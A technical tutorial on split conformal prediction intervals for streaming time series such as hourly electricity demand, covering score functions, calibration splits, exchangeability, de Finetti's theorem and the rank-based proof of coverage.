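# Conformal prediction intervals for streaming time series: the recipe, the exchangeability assumption and the coverage guarantee

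## Prediction intervals for data that arrive one at a time

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a forecast that contains the true value with a probability chosen in advance. It sets the interval's width from the forecaster's past errors and works with any forecaster, from a running average to a neural network. The theory is simplest for data whose order carries no information. Time series are harder because their values come in sequence and often depend on one another.

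Hourly electricity demand is a typical example. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) adds the past hour's demand to its public grid monitor every hour and posts forecasts for the day each morning (EIA, *Product Highlight*, 2022). Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, uses the term "streaming time series" for a series like this, with no fixed end and with observations that arrive singly instead of in batches. A grid operator who must decide how much generating capacity to keep in reserve repeatedly forecasts the next value, states an interval around the forecast, sees the value and adds it to the record.

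Every morning the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the state's power grid, publishes a forecast of the load in each hour of the following day, and later it publishes the load it served. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, put 90% intervals around those forecasts for 111,010 hours between January 2014 and August 2026. The intervals were on average 1,017 megawatts (MW) wide, or 5.8% of the forecast.

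### From residuals to quantiles

Write $Y_t$ for the value at time $t$ and $\hat Y_t$ for the single number that the forecaster predicts for it beforehand. That number is the point forecast. The residual is the difference $Y_t - \hat Y_t$: if the forecast was 17,500 MW and demand came to 17,900 MW, the residual is +400 MW. A score is a number that says how badly the observation fits the forecast, with larger values meaning a worse fit. The usual score is the absolute residual,

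$$S_t = |Y_t - \hat Y_t|,$$

so that an error of 400 MW in either direction scores 400. Other choices are possible. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a score that divides the absolute residual by an estimate of the current noise, which makes the interval wider when the series is volatile.

The user also picks an error level, $\alpha$, which is the acceptable share of misses. An error level of 0.1 means a target of 90% coverage.

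The width comes from the sorted past scores. The $k$-th order statistic, $S_{(k)}$, is the $k$-th smallest score. If the last five scores, in MW, are 120, 450, 80, 300 and 210, the sorted list is 80, 120, 210, 300, 450, so $S_{(1)} = 80$ and $S_{(4)} = 300$. The empirical quantile at level $\tau$ is the smallest value with at least a fraction $\tau$ of the list at or below it. For a list of $n$ numbers, this is the order statistic at position $\tau n$, rounded up. The 0.8-quantile of the five scores is therefore the fourth smallest, 300 MW, and the 0.9-quantile is the fifth smallest, 450 MW, because $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ rounds up to 5.

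If nine tenths of past scores were at most $q$, then the point forecast plus or minus $q$ should contain about nine tenths of future values. Conformal prediction slightly corrects the rank used to choose $q$, which makes the coverage probability provably at least nine tenths under an assumption that time series usually violate.

### Fisher's interval and Czuber's numbers

Prediction intervals are much older than conformal prediction. A prediction interval is a range for one observation that has not yet arrived, whereas a confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as a population mean. A prediction interval therefore has to allow for the scatter of single observations as well as uncertainty about the mean.

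R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, gave a rule for such an interval in 1935. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, use it as their starting point. The rule applies to independent draws $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ from a normal distribution whose mean and variance nobody knows. Take the average $\bar z_{n-1}$ of the draws so far and their standard deviation $s_{n-1}$. The 95% interval for the next draw $z_n$ is

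$$\bar z_{n-1} \pm t\, s_{n-1} \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}},$$

where $t$ is the point that Student's t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability 2.5%. The square root is there because the average is itself an estimate. The next draw has variance $\sigma^2$ around the true mean and the average of $n-1$ draws has variance $\sigma^2/(n-1)$, so their difference has variance $\sigma^2 n/(n-1)$. For normal data the coverage is exactly 95%, whatever the mean and variance.

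Shafer and Vovk try the rule on numbers from 1900. Students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber drew balls, with replacement, from an urn that held six balls numbered 1 to 6, and after every 100 draws they wrote down how often ball 1 had come up. The first 19 counts lie between 10 and 22, with an average of 16.53 and a standard deviation of 3.32. With $t = 2.101$, Shafer and Vovk give the interval as 9.55 to 23.51. The twentieth count was 16, well inside. (Their endpoints leave out the square-root factor. Including it gives roughly 9.4 to 23.7, and the whole numbers inside are the same, 10 to 23.)

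A 95% confidence interval for the mean, computed from the same 19 counts, runs from about 14.9 to 18.1. It contains this urn's true mean of 100/6, or about 16.67. But only 9 of the 19 counts fall in it, and if it were used to predict the next count, it would miss about half the time.

Fisher's rule suits Czuber's counts because a count out of 100 draws is close to normal. The rule is less accurate for some other data. Suppose the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, and there are so many of them that the mean and variance are almost exactly known. A nominal 95% interval then misses 6.3% of the time instead of 5%, which is tolerable, but a nominal 99% interval misses 2.6% of the time instead of 1%.

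With time series, the shape of the distribution is often a smaller worry than the forecasting model. The model describes how each value depends on earlier ones, and the standard interval formulas assume that it is right. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warned that such intervals tend to be too narrow, because forecasts of new data are often worse than the model's fit to old data would suggest. For exponential smoothing, a common family of models, nominal 95% intervals may contain only 71% to 87% of the values held back for testing, according to the statistician Rob Hyndman in *Prediction intervals too narrow*, on R-bloggers. He attributes this to sources of uncertainty that the formulas leave out, such as the parameter estimates and the choice of model. A forecaster could try to account for each source separately. Conformal prediction instead measures the errors on data that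 the model was not fitted to, which include the effects of a badly chosen model as well as other sources of error.

### Coverage as a probability and as a count

The figures of 71% to 87% are shares of actual intervals that contained the value, or realized coverage. If eight of ten hourly intervals contained the demand, realized coverage is 80%. Marginal coverage, by contrast, is a probability. For an interval $C$ computed from $n$ past observations, the requirement is

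$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

and the probability averages over everything random, meaning both the past data that set the width of the interval and the next value.

High marginal coverage does not by itself ensure high realized coverage. A forecaster could roll a ten-sided die once, on the first morning. If it lands on 1, the forecaster gives an empty interval every hour from then on, and otherwise gives the whole number line every hour. Each interval has a marginal coverage of exactly 90%, but the realized coverage of the run is either 0% or 100%. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer raise the same point against the textbook intervals of linear regression, where the right error probability for each prediction does not alone imply that the long-run frequency of errors is close to it.

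Fang also stresses that a user has only one calibration set, the past observations whose scores determine the interval's width, and cannot average over others that might have occurred. Given that one set, the probability of a miss can be well above $\alpha$. The probability of a hit with the calibration data held fixed is called calibration-conditional coverage. In the die example, it is 0 or 1 once the die has landed.

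The New York intervals show how much realized coverage can vary in practice. The simpler of the two methods Zhai and colleagues ran treats each hour of the day separately. It corrects the forecast by the median percentage error over 730 days and sets the interval width from the errors of the next 730 days. Over the whole period, the intervals contained 89.5% of the loads, against a target of 90%, but yearly coverage ranged from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019. Chance alone cannot produce that spread. If every hour were an independent trial with a 90% chance of a hit, a full year's coverage would typically differ from 90% by about 0.3 percentage points, and 2016 fell short by 6.7.

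### Origins of the method

Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman, Glenn Shafer and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s on. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, traces it to discussions in the summer of 1996 with Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik, who was then working on support vector machines, a classification method. Until then, Vovk had thought it too narrow to assume that data are independent draws from one distribution, but he changed his mind when he saw how much Vapnik could build on that assumption. Gammerman presented an early form of the method in a lecture in December 1997, and the first papers soon followed. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published the book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* in 2005, with a second edition in 2022.

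Conformal prediction was designed for on-line prediction, in which the forecaster sees each value before predicting the next, so the record keeps growing. Shafer and Vovk think Fisher probably intended his 1935 rule for a series of separate problems, each with its own data. The original version of conformal prediction takes a lot of computation because the user has to refit the model for every candidate value of the next observation. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided this refitting with the split version, which fits the model once on one part of the data and computes the scores on the rest. Lei and colleagues studied the split version for regression in 2018, and most work on time series starts from it.

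### Where order matters

The split version meets the marginal coverage requirement for any forecaster, however inaccurate, if the past scores and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Forecast errors can violate this condition in more than one way.

The distribution of forecast errors can change over time, which is called drift. A series is stationary if its joint distribution stays the same when it is shifted in time. For example, the values at 3:00 and 4:00, taken as a pair, must have the same distribution as those at 9:00 and 10:00, and the same must hold for longer stretches. Demand is not stationary, because it varies with the hour, the weekday and the temperature. Forecast errors are closer to stationary, because the forecaster has already allowed for those patterns, but their distribution changes too. In January 2005 the median error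 of the New York forecasts shifted by about 2.5 percentage points, so Zhai and colleagues dropped all earlier data. That shift is almost as large as the half-width of their average interval for 2014 to 2026, which is 2.9 points.

The other is dependence between neighbors, which can be present even when nothing drifts. Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own values a fixed number of steps earlier. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, experiment with a family of series that includes the following example. Let $W_1, W_2, \ldots$ be independent standard normal variables, and let each forecast error be the sum of the two latest, $e_t = W_{t-1} + W_t$. Neighboring errors share one of their two terms, so their correlation is 1/2. Errors two steps apart share no terms, so their correlation is 0. This series is stationary but not exchangeable.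 Swapping the last two entries of $e_1, e_2, e_3$ gives $e_1, e_3, e_2$, whose first two entries have correlation 0 instead of 1/2, so the reordered list has a different joint distribution.

Real errors can stay correlated for much longer than two steps. Zhai and colleagues estimated the Hurst exponent for 264 series of errors from New York State and its zones. The exponent measures persistence and equals 0.5 for a series without long-range dependence. All the estimates were above 0.5, with a median of 0.749.

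Nguyen, Barber and colleagues write in *Preface to 'Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction'* that "the most radical deviation from exchangeability happens in time series." Yet the split method, applied to time series without adjustment, often comes close to its target coverage, as it did for New York loads over twelve years. Barber and Pananjady ask, "how can a framework whose justification relies on exchangeability perform so well?" An answer also has to explain why one load in six fell outside its interval in 2016.

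## The split conformal recipe, step by step

Split conformal prediction needs a record of past values, a forecasting method and an error level $\alpha$. It has five steps.

1. Divide the record into a training part and a calibration set, and fit the forecasting model on the training part only.
2. Use the fitted model to forecast each of the $n$ values in the calibration set, and compute the scores $S_i = |Y_i - \hat Y_i|$.
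3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, $S_{(1)} \le S_{(2)} \le \ldots \le S_{(n)}$.
4. Compute $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and set $\hat q = S_{(k)}$. If $k$ is larger than $n$, set $\hat q = \infty$.
5. Forecast the next value and report the interval from $\hat Y_{n+1} - \hat q$ to $\hat Y_{n+1} + \hat q$.

The number $\hat q$ is the conformal quantile. After the model is fitted once, computing $\hat q$ takes only subtraction, sorting and looking up one entry in the sorted list.

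Suppose the ten calibration scores, in time order, are 2, 5, 1, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 7, 9. Sorted, they are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12. For $\alpha = 0.2$, $k$ is $0.8 \times 11 = 8.8$, rounded up to 9, and the ninth smallest score is 9. If the model forecasts 100, the interval runs from 91 to 109. The interval doesn't depend on the time order of the scores or on the size of the largest one, so it would be the same if the 12 were 1,200.

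### Why n + 1

The plain 80% quantile of the ten scores is the eighth smallest, because $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. It would give an interval from 92 to 108. A new value falls inside this interval less than 80% of the time, even though eight of the ten calibration scores are at most 8.

The ten sorted scores divide the number line into eleven gaps, with one below the smallest score, nine between neighbors and one above the largest. If the scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the next score is equally likely to land in any gap, as the next section proves. Eight gaps lie below the eighth smallest score, so using the plain quantile gives a coverage probability of 8/11, or 72.7%. The ninth smallest score gives 9/11, or 81.8%. Step 4 picks the ninth because it is the smallest score that gives at least 80% coverage.

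The shortfall of the plain quantile shrinks quickly as the calibration set grows:

| Calibration scores | Plain 80% quantile | Its coverage | Conformal quantile | Its coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8th smallest | 72.7% | 9th smallest | 81.8% |
| 100 | 80th | 79.2% | 81st | 80.2% |
| 1,000 | 800th | 79.9% | 801st | 80.0% |

Some papers omit the correction when the calibration set is large. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022), for example, uses the plain quantile and instead includes a small allowance for lost coverage in its guarantee.

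*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) expresses the correction as a quantile level of $(1-\alpha)(1 + 1/n)$, which is 0.88 for the ten scores and again selects the ninth. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead lower the limit on misses within the calibration set from $\alpha$ to $\alpha - (1-\alpha)/n$. For the ten scores, the limit falls from 20% to 12%, so at most one score may exceed $\hat q$.

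Software can get the rank slightly wrong. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives Python code that uses the numerical library NumPy to compute the quantile at level $k/n$ with the option "higher". For the ten scores this returns 12 instead of 9. NumPy multiplies the level by $n-1$, which gives 8.1, rounds up to 9 and counts positions from zero, so it returns the tenth score. The interval is then 88 to 112, which is wider than necessary but does not lose coverage. Sorting the scores and taking the $k$-th smallest avoids the problem.

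A different mistake does reduce coverage. *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists* (Paul and Schaffer, 2024) works through an example with ten calibration values, a 50% target and a forecast of 102.77. The sixth smallest score is 8.24, so step 5 gives 94.53 to 111.01. The paper reports 95.54 to 111.01 because it uses the lowest and highest calibration values with scores of at most 8.24 as endpoints. An interval built this way leaves out the strip between the outermost calibration value and the correct endpoint. When the next value is within $\hat q$ of the forecast, it falls in that strip one time in six, so coverage drops from 6/11 to 5/11, or 45.5%. The formal algorithm later in the paper has the right endpoints.

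### The smallest usable calibration set

The interval is finite only if $k$ is at most $n$. Since $n$ is a whole number, rounding up does not affect that condition, and it simplifies as follows:

$$(1-\alpha)(n+1) \le n \iff 1 \le \alpha(n+1) \iff n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

A 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 scores, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99. Collecting 99 scores takes about four days with hourly data and more than eight years with monthly data.

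With eight scores and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 8.1 rounded up to 9, but the list has no ninth entry. Using the largest score would give a coverage probability of only 8/9, or 88.9%. The data don't limit how far the next error might exceed the largest one so far, so without assumptions about the distribution, the only interval guaranteed to reach 90% coverage is the whole number line. That interval is uninformative, and a finite one requires more calibration scores or a larger $\alpha$.

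At the minimum calibration size, the interval is finite, but $\hat q$ is the largest score, so a single outlier can set the width. With 19 scores and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat q$ is the second largest score, so it takes more than one outlier to distort the width this way.

### Why the scores must come from data the model has not seen

The split is needed because fitting a model chooses parameters that make the residuals on the training data small, so those residuals understate the errors on new data. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, the preprint of their 2018 journal article, warn that intervals built by fitting the model on the whole record and using its residuals on the same data "can grossly undercover".

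In linear regression, errors on new data can be much larger than training residuals. With 50 inputs, 50 free coefficients, 100 training observations and noise variance 1, the squared training residuals average only $1 - 50/100 = 0.5$. The average squared error on a new observation is the noise variance plus a term for the error in the estimated coefficients. For independent standard normal inputs, Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, give this term as $d/(n_1 - d - 1)$, with $d$ inputs and $n_1$ training observations. Here the term is 50/49, so new squared errors average about 2.02, about four times the training figure. If the noise is normal, an interval wide enough for 90% of the training residuals, about ±1.2, contains only about 59% of new values. Covering 90% of new values requires about ±2.3.

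Training residuals can understate the prediction error even more when the model is more flexible. A model that memorizes its training data has training residuals of zero, so an interval built from them would have zero width. Romano and colleagues note that deep neural networks often predict best when their training error is nearly zero. Calibration residuals do not have this bias, because the model was fitted without the calibration data.

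### What the split costs

The model cannot learn from values in the calibration set. A smaller training set makes the forecasts less accurate, which raises the scores and widens the interval. A smaller calibration set makes the conformal quantile less precise. Many published experiments split the data into equal halves. Lei and colleagues do so for simplicity, but suggest a complex model may benefit from a larger training set.

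Das and colleagues worked out which split gives the shortest intervals when the noise is independent across observations. For linear regression, the training part and the calibration set should grow at the same rate, and equal halves gave about the shortest intervals in their simulations. For kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar past cases, the training part should grow faster, roughly as the calibration size to the power $1 + d/4$ for $d$ inputs. Because these growth rates don't fix the exact proportions, Das and colleagues suggest trying several proportions on small subsets of the data and scaling up the ones that give the shortest intervals.

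The interval also depends on the random split. One can make $N$ splits, build an interval from each at error level $\alpha/N$ and keep only the values that lie in all of them. Lei and colleagues show that under fairly general conditions this intersection is wider than the interval from one split, and they recommend a single split. The stricter error level also raises the minimum size of each calibration set, from 9 scores to 99 with ten splits and $\alpha = 0.1$.

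### Splitting in time order

Time series are usually split by date. Barber and Pananjady, for example, train on the first $n_0$ points and calibrate on the rest. A random split would scatter the calibration hours among the training hours, so a flexible model could be trained on demand at 2:00 and 4:00 and calibrated on 3:00. If neighboring errors are correlated, its calibration residuals would then be smaller than its errors on future hours.

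Many forecasters use the last $L$ observations as inputs. In Barber and Pananjady's setup, the first $L$ calibration points then serve only as inputs and produce no scores. With a calibration set of 400 hours and a forecaster that looks back 24 hours, 376 scores remain, so $n = 376$ in step 4. Splitting by date does not make the training and calibration sets independent, because the earliest calibration points come right after the training data and can depend on them strongly.

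Splitting by date also keeps the newest data out of the model. If the calibration set covers the latest 730 days, the most recent training value is two years old. A user who receives forecasts from elsewhere has no model to fit and can use every recorded error as a score. The New York load forecasts also come from elsewhere, but Zhai and colleagues fit a correction to them, so they estimate the correction and the interval width on separate days.

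### Other scores

With the absolute residual as the score, every interval has the same width until the calibration scores change. Other score functions give prediction sets of other shapes. In general, the prediction set contains every value $y$ whose score, computed as if $y$ were the next observation, is at most $\hat q$. The coverage guarantee is the same for any score function that the user fixes without looking at the calibration set. A user who tries five score functions and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals on the calibration set breaks this condition. Such comparisons belong in the training part.

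The guarantee holds even when the prediction set is not useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that scores made of random noise still give valid coverage, but the prediction sets are then random samples of the possible outcomes.

**Signed residuals with two quantiles.** Forecasts that run too low, or errors with one long tail, call for an interval that reaches further on one side. Let $R_i = Y_i - \hat Y_i$ keep its sign, and divide the error level into a lower part $\alpha_L$ and an upper part $\alpha_U$ that add up to $\alpha$. The interval is

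$$\left[\hat Y_{n+1} + R_{(l)},\ \hat Y_{n+1} + R_{(u)}\right], \qquad l = \lfloor \alpha_L (n+1) \rfloor, \quad u = \lceil (1-\alpha_U)(n+1) \rceil,$$

where $\lfloor\,\rfloor$ means rounding down.

Suppose the residuals behind the ten scores were +2, +5, −1, −4, +8, −3, +6, +12, +7 and +9, so the forecasts were mostly too low. With $\alpha_L = \alpha_U = 0.1$, $l = 1$ and $u = 10$, which select the smallest residual, −4, and the largest, +12. For a forecast of 100, the interval is 96 to 112, which is 16 wide instead of 18 and is shifted upward. Under exchangeability, the next value falls below the interval with probability 1/11 and above it with probability 1/11, so the coverage is again 9/11.

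A constant bias in the forecasts shifts both quantiles equally, so the interval's width stays the same, whereas the same bias can widen an interval based on absolute residuals. However, each tail needs enough scores of its own, so a 90% interval with 5% on each side takes at least 19 scores instead of 9. A grid operator who worries only about shortages can set $\alpha_L = 0$ and use just the upper limit, which is 109 for these residuals and $\alpha = 0.2$.

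**Residuals divided by an estimated spread.** Here a second model, also fitted on the training part, estimates the typical size of the error, $\hat\sigma_i$, for each observation. The score and the interval are

$$S_i = \frac{|Y_i - \hat Y_i|}{\hat\sigma_i}, \qquad \hat Y_{n+1} \pm \hat q\,\hat\sigma_{n+1}.$$

If $\hat q$ is 1.5, the interval is ±6 when the estimated spread is 4 and ±15 when it is 10. An estimate that is half the true spread everywhere does no harm, because $\hat q$ doubles to compensate. If the ratio of estimated to true spread varies, some intervals are too wide and others too narrow. Romano and colleagues explain that the spread model is fitted to training residuals, which are too small, and that if the forecasting model overfits badly, these residuals are a poor guide to where the real errors are large. When the true spread is constant, the method tends to give wider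 intervals than plain absolute residuals. The score can also become very large where the estimated spread is close to zero, and a common fix is to add a constant to $\hat\sigma_i$.

**Quantile-regression scores.** Romano and colleagues start from a model that predicts a lower and an upper quantile of the next value instead of a single number. It learns the quantile at level $\tau$ by minimizing the pinball loss, which is $\tau$ per unit of error when the prediction is too low and $1-\tau$ per unit when it is too high. At $\tau = 0.95$, the loss per unit is 19 times as large when the prediction is too low, which pushes the prediction up until only about 5% of values lie above it.

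Call the two predictions $\hat t^{\,lo}$ and $\hat t^{\,hi}$. The score is the signed distance from the observation to the nearer end of the predicted range,

$$S_i = \max\{\hat t^{\,lo}_i - Y_i,\ Y_i - \hat t^{\,hi}_i\},$$

and the interval is $[\hat t^{\,lo}_{n+1} - \hat q,\ \hat t^{\,hi}_{n+1} + \hat q]$. If the model predicts 93 to 106, a value of 110 scores 4 and a value of 90 scores 3. A value of 100 scores −6, because it lies inside the range, 6 units from the nearer end. A positive $\hat q$ widens the predicted range at both ends, and a negative one narrows it.

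Romano and colleagues compared the three kinds of score that have a single quantile on eleven public datasets, including medical spending and bike rentals, with a target of 90%. They divided each outcome by its mean absolute value, so a width of 1 equals the average size of the outcome. Average coverage was between 89.9% and 90.3% in all six cases below, but the average widths differed a great deal:

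| Underlying model | Absolute residual | Divided by estimated spread | Quantile-regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.24 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Neural network | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.40 |

The comparison used random splits of these datasets, so it does not test performance on ordered data. Without the conformal step, the neural network's quantile predictions averaged 88.5% coverage and a width of 1.49, even though the network could also train on the calibration data. Correcting the lower and upper ends separately, which guarantees the error level on each side, raised the average width of the network's conformal intervals from 1.40 to 1.58.

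## Exchangeability and the rank proof of coverage

The guarantee for the split recipe rests on one assumption about the scores, which is that they are exchangeable. Random variables $S_1, \ldots, S_m$ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. For every permutation $\sigma$ of the positions 1 to $m$,

$$(S_1, \ldots, S_m) \stackrel{d}{=} (S_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, S_{\sigma(m)}),$$

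where the $d$ over the equals sign means that both lists have the same distribution. If the variables are whole numbers, for example, the list 3, 7, 7 must have the same probability as 7, 3, 7 and 7, 7, 3. The condition concerns the probabilities of the possible orders, so it can hold even though a record in hand has only one order.

### Between independence and identical distribution

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, because the probability of a list is a product, which does not depend on the order of its factors. Exchangeable variables all have the same distribution. Swapping the first and fifth variables does not change the joint distribution, so the first entry has the same distribution whether it is $S_1$ or $S_5$. The same argument shows that every pair has the same joint distribution, and therefore the same correlation.

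Identically distributed variables need not be exchangeable. For example, the moving-average errors $e_t = W_{t-1} + W_t$ from the first section all have the same distribution but are not exchangeable. Variables can also be exchangeable without being independent.

Draws without replacement are exchangeable but not independent. Suppose an urn holds two red and three black balls, and someone draws three without putting any back. The probability of red, black, black is $\frac25 \cdot \frac34 \cdot \frac23 = \frac15$. The probability of black, red, black is $\frac35 \cdot \frac24 \cdot \frac23 = \frac15$, and black, black, red gives the same result, because only the order of the numerators changes. The draws are dependent because a red ball on the first draw lowers the chance of red on the second from 2/5 to 1/4. Czuber's students put each ball back, which made their draws independent.

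Draws from Pólya's urn are instead positively dependent. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each drawn ball goes back with another of the same color, so a red ball on the first draw raises the chance of red on the second from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability of red, red, black is $\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac14 = \frac1{12}$. Red, black, red has probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac13 \cdot \frac24 = \frac1{12}$, as does black, red, red.

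*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives the example closest to forecasting. Let $W_i = X_i + Z$, where the $X_i$ are independent draws from one distribution and $Z$ is a single random number, independent of the $X_i$ and shared by every $W_i$. The $W_i$ could be the errors of a load forecast that relies on a badly calibrated thermometer, which shifts every forecast by the same unknown amount $Z$. The remaining errors $X_i$ are independent from hour to hour. If $Z$ has a standard deviation of 300 MW and the $X_i$ have one of 100 MW, the correlation between any two forecast errors is $300^2/(300^2 + 100^2) = 0.9$.

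These errors are strongly dependent but exchangeable. With $Z$ held fixed, they are independent draws from one distribution. Averaging over $Z$ gives

$$P(W_1 \le w_1, \ldots, W_m \le w_m) = E\left[F(w_1 - Z) \cdots F(w_m - Z)\right],$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that $X_i$ is at most $x$. The product on the right has the same value in any order. So errors with a correlation of 0.9 can be exchangeable, while the moving-average errors, whose correlations never exceed 0.5, are not. Exchangeability allows dependence of any strength as long as it is the same whichever errors one picks and in whatever order.

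### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1929 that the offset construction is in a sense the only way to build an infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones. Every such sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a probability distribution at random and then drawn all the values independently from it. Hewitt and Savage extended the result to much more general variables in 1955.

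In the thermometer example, picking the distribution amounts to picking $Z$. In Pólya's urn, it amounts to picking a number $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and using it as the chance of red on every draw. The probability of red, red, black is then the average of $p^2(1-p)$ over all $p$, which is $\frac13 - \frac14 = \frac1{12}$, matching the value computed directly from the urn. Over a long run, the share of red balls approaches $p$, which differs from run to run.

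The theorem shows how restrictive exchangeability is for a stream of data. Once the distribution has been picked, nothing depends on time, so an exchangeable stream has no trend, daily cycle or fading shocks. The latest ten values predict the next one no better than any other ten. Vovk quotes Shafer's reminder that Leibniz made a similar objection in letters to Jacob Bernoulli, who proved the first law of large numbers. Leibniz argued that causes change, and so probabilities change too.

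The theorem can fail for finite sequences. Drawing both balls without replacement from an urn with one red and one black ball gives red–black or black–red, each with probability 1/2. The draws are therefore exchangeable, and they never have the same color. Independent draws that are each red with probability $p$ have the same color with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is at least 1/2. This bound still holds if $p$ is chosen at random, so no mixture of independent draws reproduces the urn's distribution.

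The representation still holds approximately for a finite sequence that is a short piece of a much longer exchangeable one, as *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) explains. According to a bound by Diaconis and Freedman, given in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), the distribution of the first $k$ values in an exchangeable sequence of $n$ zeros and ones is within a total variation distance of $4k/n$ of a mixture of independent draws. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the first 10 values out of 1,000, the two probabilities therefore differ by at most 0.04 for any event.

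The coverage proof does not need de Finetti's theorem. It needs just $n+1$ exchangeable scores, whether or not the sequence could continue.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ be the calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ the score of the next observation. Take $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ and $\hat q$ from the recipe. If the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable, then

$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

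If ties between scores also have probability zero, then

$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C) = \frac{k}{n+1} < 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Assume for now that there are no ties and that $k$ is at most $n$. The proof has four steps.

1. *Coverage is an event about scores.* The interval contains every value whose score is at most $\hat q$. It therefore contains $Y_{n+1}$ exactly when $S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}$, where $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ old scores.

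2. *The new score can join the list.* Let $T$ be the $k$-th smallest of all $n+1$ scores, including the new one. Then $S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}$ exactly when $S_{n+1} \le T$. To see this, suppose first that $S_{n+1} \le T$. Adding a number to a list can never raise its $k$-th smallest entry, so $T \le S_{(k)}$, and hence $S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}$. Now suppose that $S_{n+1} > T$. The new score is then not among the $k$ smallest, so removing it leaves the $k$-th smallest entry where it was. That means $S_{(k)} = T$, and hence $S_{n+1} > S_{(k)}$.

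3. *Every rank is equally likely.* Let $R_i$ be the rank of $S_i$ among all $n+1$ scores. Exchanging the positions of $S_i$ and $S_{n+1}$ leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so $P(R_i = r) = P(R_{n+1} = r)$ for every rank $r$. Exactly one of the $n+1$ scores holds rank $r$, so these $n+1$ equal probabilities add up to 1, and each of them is $1/(n+1)$.

4. *Count the ranks.* The new score is at most $T$ exactly when its rank is at most $k$. There are $k$ such ranks, each with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the coverage probability is $k/(n+1)$.

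Since $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up, it is at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and less than $(1-\alpha)(n+1)+1$. Dividing by $n+1$ gives the two bounds, so the coverage, $k/(n+1)$, is at least $1-\alpha$ and less than $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. If $k = n+1$, the interval is the whole number line and its coverage is 1, which also equals $k/(n+1)$.

Exchangeability enters only in step 3, where it makes $P(R_i = r)$ the same for every $i$. The other steps are arithmetic and hold for any list of numbers. Step 2 makes the symmetry argument possible by moving from the threshold $S_{(k)}$, which leaves out the new score, to $T$, which depends on all $n+1$ scores in the same way. *Making learning more transparent using conformalized performance prediction* (Holland, 2020) calls step 2 the key observation.

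In the worked example, the ten sorted scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $k = 9$. If the new score is 10, the ninth smallest score is 9 both among the ten old scores and among all eleven, so both comparisons give a miss. If the new score is 8.5, the ninth smallest is 9 among the old scores and 8.5 among all eleven, so both comparisons give a hit.

The 9/11 can be checked by treating each of the eleven scores 1 to 10 and 12 in turn as the new one. If the new score is 10 or 12, the ninth smallest of the other ten is 9, and the interval misses. If it is one of the nine smaller scores, the ninth smallest of the other ten is 10, and the interval covers. Under exchangeability, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the new score, so the coverage is 9/11, or 81.8%, which lies between the bounds of 80% and 89.1%. The threshold depends on which score is new, so the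 81.8% is marginal coverage, not the calibration-conditional coverage for a particular set of ten scores.

### Ties

When scores tie, their ranks are no longer unique, so step 3 must be changed. *Who Wins Where?* (2026) and Kuchibhotla both break ties at random. Each score gets its own independent random number, and when two scores are equal, the one with the smaller random number ranks first. All $n+1$ ranks are then distinct, and by the same symmetry the new score holds each of them with probability $1/(n+1)$. If the interval misses, then $S_{n+1} > S_{(k)}$, so at least $k$ old scores are strictly smaller than the new one and its rank is at least $k+1$. A rank that high has probability $1 - k/(n+1)$, so the chance of a miss is at most $\alpha$. The random numbers are used only in the proof, and the user computes the interval as before.

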